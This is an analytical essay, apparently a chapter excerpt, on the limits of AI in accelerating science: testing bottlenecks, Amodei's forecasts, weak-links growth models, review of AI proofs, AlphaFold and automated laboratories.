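Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that confirmation limits how much AI can speed up science. Agents now produce many ideas and candidate solutions cheaply, but testing them still depends on laboratories and institutions, which makes it "costly and slow".

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, DeepMind's agent for proposing hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first matched his team's finding that the bacteria's resistance travels between host species by using tails taken from viruses. Penadés could recognise the right explanation because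 his team had already done the experiments, whereas another scientist would still have had to test all five.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested Co-Scientist's suggestions in a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two drugs and the agent chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The sample is tiny, and if two of the five drugs work and the choices are random, both will be on the agent's list three times in ten.

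The biologist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists what else takes time in biomedical research. Cells have to grow. Mice have to breed until they have the right genes, which takes many months, and some must then age before they show any effect. Committees have to approve work on people and animals. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application. Blekhman points out that if reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

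Blekhman also describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Much of the speed came from an in-house mouse facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. He presents this as evidence that AI wasn't the bottleneck, but it also shows that a laboratory with enough money can remove many of the delays on his list. He largely agrees, and wants funders, universities and journals to shorten the delays they cause.

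The validation argument is weaker in mathematics and computer science, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Cory-Wright argues more broadly in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that each field has its own kind of test, from mathematical consistency in physics to clinical trials in medicine, so no single method could speed them all up.

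A slow test also limits output only if few tests can run at once. A thousand dishes of cells can grow in the same two weeks as one, and De Jonghe and colleagues tested 539 variants of *RNU4-2* in one experiment. Astronomers who are short of spectra cannot do the same with a telescope that observes one object at a time. Biologists are limited more by the number of experiments that must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last.

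### Decades of biology in a few years

Amodei accepts most of these limits and still expects a very large gain. In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He names five things that would hold it back:

- Cells, animals and hardware run at their own speed.
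- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them, so he doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, unless it got a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict.
- Laws and people's habits slow things down, as with clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

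In biology he nevertheless expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that major discoveries, usually tools such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap sequencing, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many could have come years earlier, and most don't depend on one another. He therefore thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, human or not.

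He is sceptical of a hundredfold gain because some experiments must come one after another. If a therapy needs ten successive rounds of experiments and each takes six months, it will take five years no matter how many copies of the AI work on it.

Amodei is less worried about clinical trials than Blekhman is. He thinks most trials are long because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. He gives the example of the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

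By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work. In Blekhman's example, it speeds up 5%. Amodei expects a larger share because he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and directs experiments, through robots or by telling people what to do. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he means AI as a tool for analysing data. On this argument, the history of classifiers, which each did one step, gives little evidence of what a system that does nearly every step could achieve.

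His evidence for the 90% is thin, and his best example supports him only partly. He says scientists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not show until 2007 that they were part of a bacterial immune system. It took them until 2012 to show that one of the system's proteins could be directed to cut a chosen piece of DNA. Much of the delay went into experiments that established what the system was. But one important step, the 2005 discovery that some of the sequences matched viruses, came from comparing published data, which an AI could have done sooner.

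A second difficulty is that the world has already tried adding researchers. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes this objection to Amodei's "country of geniuses", and argues that there will still be barriers to implementing ideas. Amodei could reply that talent matters more than numbers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science* that optimistic forecasts also help the heads of AI companies raise money.

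Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* doubts anyone can be confident that the bottlenecks he names cannot be sped up or avoided. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) accepts that AI will transform science but is ambivalent about claims as large as his. It notes that scientists' use of AI has been growing almost exponentially for well over a decade. Biology has not sped up tenfold in that time, but the AI of those years was far weaker than the kind Amodei assumes.

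### The task that machines do worst

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published an economic model in which many tasks all have to be done, and AI gradually takes them over in both production and research. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task. Until then, the tasks that are hard to improve limit growth and absorb a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

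Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter. A version with two equally weighted tasks shows the idea:

Y = (0.5 × A^*r* + 0.5 × B^*r*)^(1/*r*).

Let A be the amount of analysis that scientists get done, B the amount of confirmation, and Y the output of findings. The number *r* describes how well one task can make up for a shortage of the other. Both tasks start at 1, so Y is also 1. If *r* = −1, the formula becomes

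Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B).

With B fixed at 1, analysing ten times as much raises Y to 1.82, and analysing 1,000 times as much raises it to 1.998. Output can at most double, however large A becomes. This is Amdahl's law for a job whose two halves originally took the same time.

For any negative *r*, A^*r* shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the limit is 0.5^(1/*r*). Economists usually give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − *r*), instead of *r*.

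| *r* | σ | Output if A = 10 | Output if A = 1,000 | Limit as A grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.64 | 0.61 | 2.14 | 2.90 | 2.96 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.69 | 8.3 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.96 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | None |

In the top row, output equals the smaller of the two tasks, as when only 50 spectra can be taken for 1,000 candidates a night. Each time *r* moves halfway to zero, the limit on output is squared. At *r* = 0 the formula becomes √(A × B), which has no limit, although output still grows much more slowly than A. The value of *r* matters much less for modest improvements than for large ones. In the rows from *r* = −1 to *r* = 0, a tenfold gain in analysis raises output between 1.8 and 3.2 times, while a thousandfold gain raises it between 2 and 32 times.

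Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They calculate that if σ is 0.3, doing a third of all tasks infinitely well would raise output by less than 20%. That third is roughly all the thinking work that people could do at a computer. Doing 95% of tasks infinitely well would multiply output by about 3.6.

The evidence on *r* comes mostly from outside the laboratory. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines tend to find a σ between 0.3 and 0.7, which would put the limit in the two-task example between 1.35 and 5. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks, and they choose 0.3. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in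 the 1970s. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share would have grown.

For research itself, the estimates conflict. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' thinking. In one of its models, the two turn out to be strong substitutes. The other model, which allows for the growing cost of experiments on the largest AI systems, gives a σ close to zero, so more thinking would add almost nothing without more computing power. The two results span nearly the whole range of the table. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that thinking and physical work combine as in the table's last row, and forecasts very fast progress.

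Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the weak-links model to research budgets in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He shows that a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of spending, making them 1% better speeds up progress by 0.2%. As machines improve, their share of spending falls, and so does the gain from further improvement. Both rise when machines take over more tasks.

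His model also lets a laboratory move its budget, which raises the limit. If analysis becomes almost free and all the money saved goes into confirmation, B doubles and the limit at *r* = −1 rises from 2 to 4. In practice the move can be slow, since astronomers who no longer have to sort candidates by eye don't automatically get a second telescope.

The main objection to all these limits is that B may not stay fixed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the final tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so most of the gain comes late, and later still if *r* is more negative. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies this possibility for AI research, with fixed computing power and staff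 and a σ of 0.61. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, those in which AI both became more efficient and took on more tasks fast enough. Efficiency alone leaves the remaining human tasks as a bottleneck, and automating more tasks alone spreads the same computing power more thinly. He leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the result is weak evidence about sciences that depend on telescopes or cell cultures.

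Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on the pace of automation. If automation continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap largely to disagreement over how seriously weak links constrain growth.

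### When people cannot keep up

If computers can check proofs, mathematicians should be among the first to find out what limits research once results are easy to confirm. In February 2026 they set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a contest called First Proof. DeepMind's Aletheia, which pairs a program that writes proofs with one that checks them for mistakes, solved six within a week. Thang Luong, who led the work, told Google DeepMind that he expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions are worth pursuing.

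Other fields have versions of the same problem. Scientists now write grant applications with AI, so good writing no longer helps reviewers tell which are worth funding, and Britain's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

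Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain indispensable for the next ten years or so, above all where data are sparse, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. They divide research into four stages (finding questions, ideas, designs and tests) and say that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the output of the whole. But they calculate overall productivity by multiplying one factor for each stage, so doubling any factor doubles the total. A slow stage therefore lowers output without capping it, unlike in Jones and Tonetti's model.

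Better tools can reduce the work of review. A mathematician reviewing a formal proof has to check only that the computer's version of the theorem means what it should. Luong wants to combine such checks with programs that can assess ordinary written arguments.

People can also use results that nobody has understood or even looked at. A patient benefits from a drug whether or not anyone knows how it works, and cosmologists measure distances using supernovae that programs have classified. If science aims at reliable predictions and treatments, human understanding is a bottleneck only where it helps to find new ones, but if the aim is for people to understand the world, no machine can do the understanding for them.

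### Predicting instead of measuring

AI could also let scientists skip some slow steps. The best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape, biologists traditionally grew crystals of the protein and scattered X-rays off them, or froze it and used an electron microscope, which could take months or years for one protein. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes from the amino acids alone, nearly as accurately as experiments. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about 1,000 times as many as biologists had determined by experiment.

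Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has described the company's prediction of 200 million protein structures as a billion years of PhD work done in one year, which works out to five years per structure. This greatly overstates the time saved, because nobody would have spent five years on most of those proteins. But predictions are now so easy to get that biologists can look at the shape of almost any protein before deciding what to study.

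AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had collected in a public archive since 1971. It also compared related proteins from many species, using data that relied on cheap DNA sequencing. Decades of measurement made the later saving possible. The archive was unusually suitable for training because every entry recorded the same kind of information in the same format. Blind contests had also tested prediction programs against new experiments every two years since 1994.

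Biologists still need experiments alongside predictions. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found errors even in some high-confidence regions. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses. Biologists still add more than 10,000 experimental structures to the archive each year, partly because they want to see a protein bound to a particular drug or changing shape. Knowing a protein's shape also leaves many questions open, such as whether a variant of uncertain significance is harmful.

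Weather forecasting is a similar case. Programs trained on decades of weather records now produce forecasts that rival the best conventional ones, but each forecast still starts from current measurements. In both fields, AI replaced a slow calculation or experiment for which a large archive of right answers already existed.

### Choosing, running and designing experiments

When scientists have to run an experiment, AI may help them choose a better one. The possible gain depends on how often experiments fail now. In supernova surveys, BTSbot already chose targets so well that perfect choices would have added few useful spectra. Drug development has more to gain from AI, because about one drug in ten that enters human trials reaches patients. A program that always picked drugs that would succeed would make trials about ten times as productive, though no program is close to that yet.

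Besides Peltz's drugs, the record includes a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, identified by Robin, an agent from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. A commenter on Blekhman's essay points out that Robin proposed an experiment with cells taken directly from the eye and fragments of its light receptors, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker and easier to get. If agents propose more and more candidates and laboratories can't test more than before, the agents' rankings will determine which ones are tested. The commenter suggests also testing a few low-ranked candidates to find out whether the rankings are any good.

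Automated laboratories could increase the number of tests. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in them, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network. DeepMind cautions that such laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage, and that robots can't make cells grow faster.

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and X-ray the products, and software identifies what they have made. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. In many cases the software had probably mistaken a known compound, with its atoms arranged less regularly, for a new one. The robots had made the samples quickly, but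 the automatic analysis wasn't reliable enough to confirm what they were.

The case for AI-designed instruments is promising but mostly untested. Amodei's argument depends on it, since he thinks new measuring tools drive most of biology's progress. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 designs, found by a program, for detectors of gravitational waves, the tiny stretches of space caused by colliding black holes. In simulations, the designs beat the best that people had proposed. Nobody has built one, and a better design doesn't remove the wait for construction, which took many years and hundreds of millions of dollars for the existing detectors. Smaller instruments, such as microscopes, would test Amodei's view sooner, because a laboratory can build one in months.

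### How typical the three fields are

This history covers particle physics, astronomy and genomics because their instruments recorded more data than people could analyse, so faster analysis had an unusually large effect. A historian with one damaged manuscript, or a doctor studying a disease with 30 known patients, is usually waiting for evidence, so instant analysis would save them little time.

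The three fields also had data that suited machine learning. A sky survey takes all its images the same way with one camera, and a sequencing machine reads mouse and human DNA in the same four letters. Cell biologists have plenty of data too, but Amodei, who used to measure proteins for a living, complains about its quality. His data did not show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it had been. An archive like that is much harder to learn from than the one used to train AlphaFold.

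Most of the tasks were also narrow. Astronomers agree on what a type Ia supernova is, and a spectrum can usually show whether an object is one. Psychiatrists can disagree about a diagnosis with no measurement to settle it, so a classifier trained on their decisions would also learn their disagreements.

For these reasons, anyone generalising from the three fields would probably overestimate what AI can do for analysis elsewhere, and may also underestimate how hard it is to confirm results. A spectrum of a bright supernova takes less than an hour and needs no ethics committee, while a trial of a drug for Alzheimer's disease can take years. Confirmation is easier in mathematics than in the three fields, because it needs no instruments and a computer can do much of the checking.

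The label "data-rich" can be misleading. Collider physicists have more events than they can analyse, yet Amodei uses them as his example of scientists who lack data, and Agrawal and colleagues contrast "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics". To choose between new theories, physicists need events for which those theories make different predictions, and no number of ordinary collisions can replace them.
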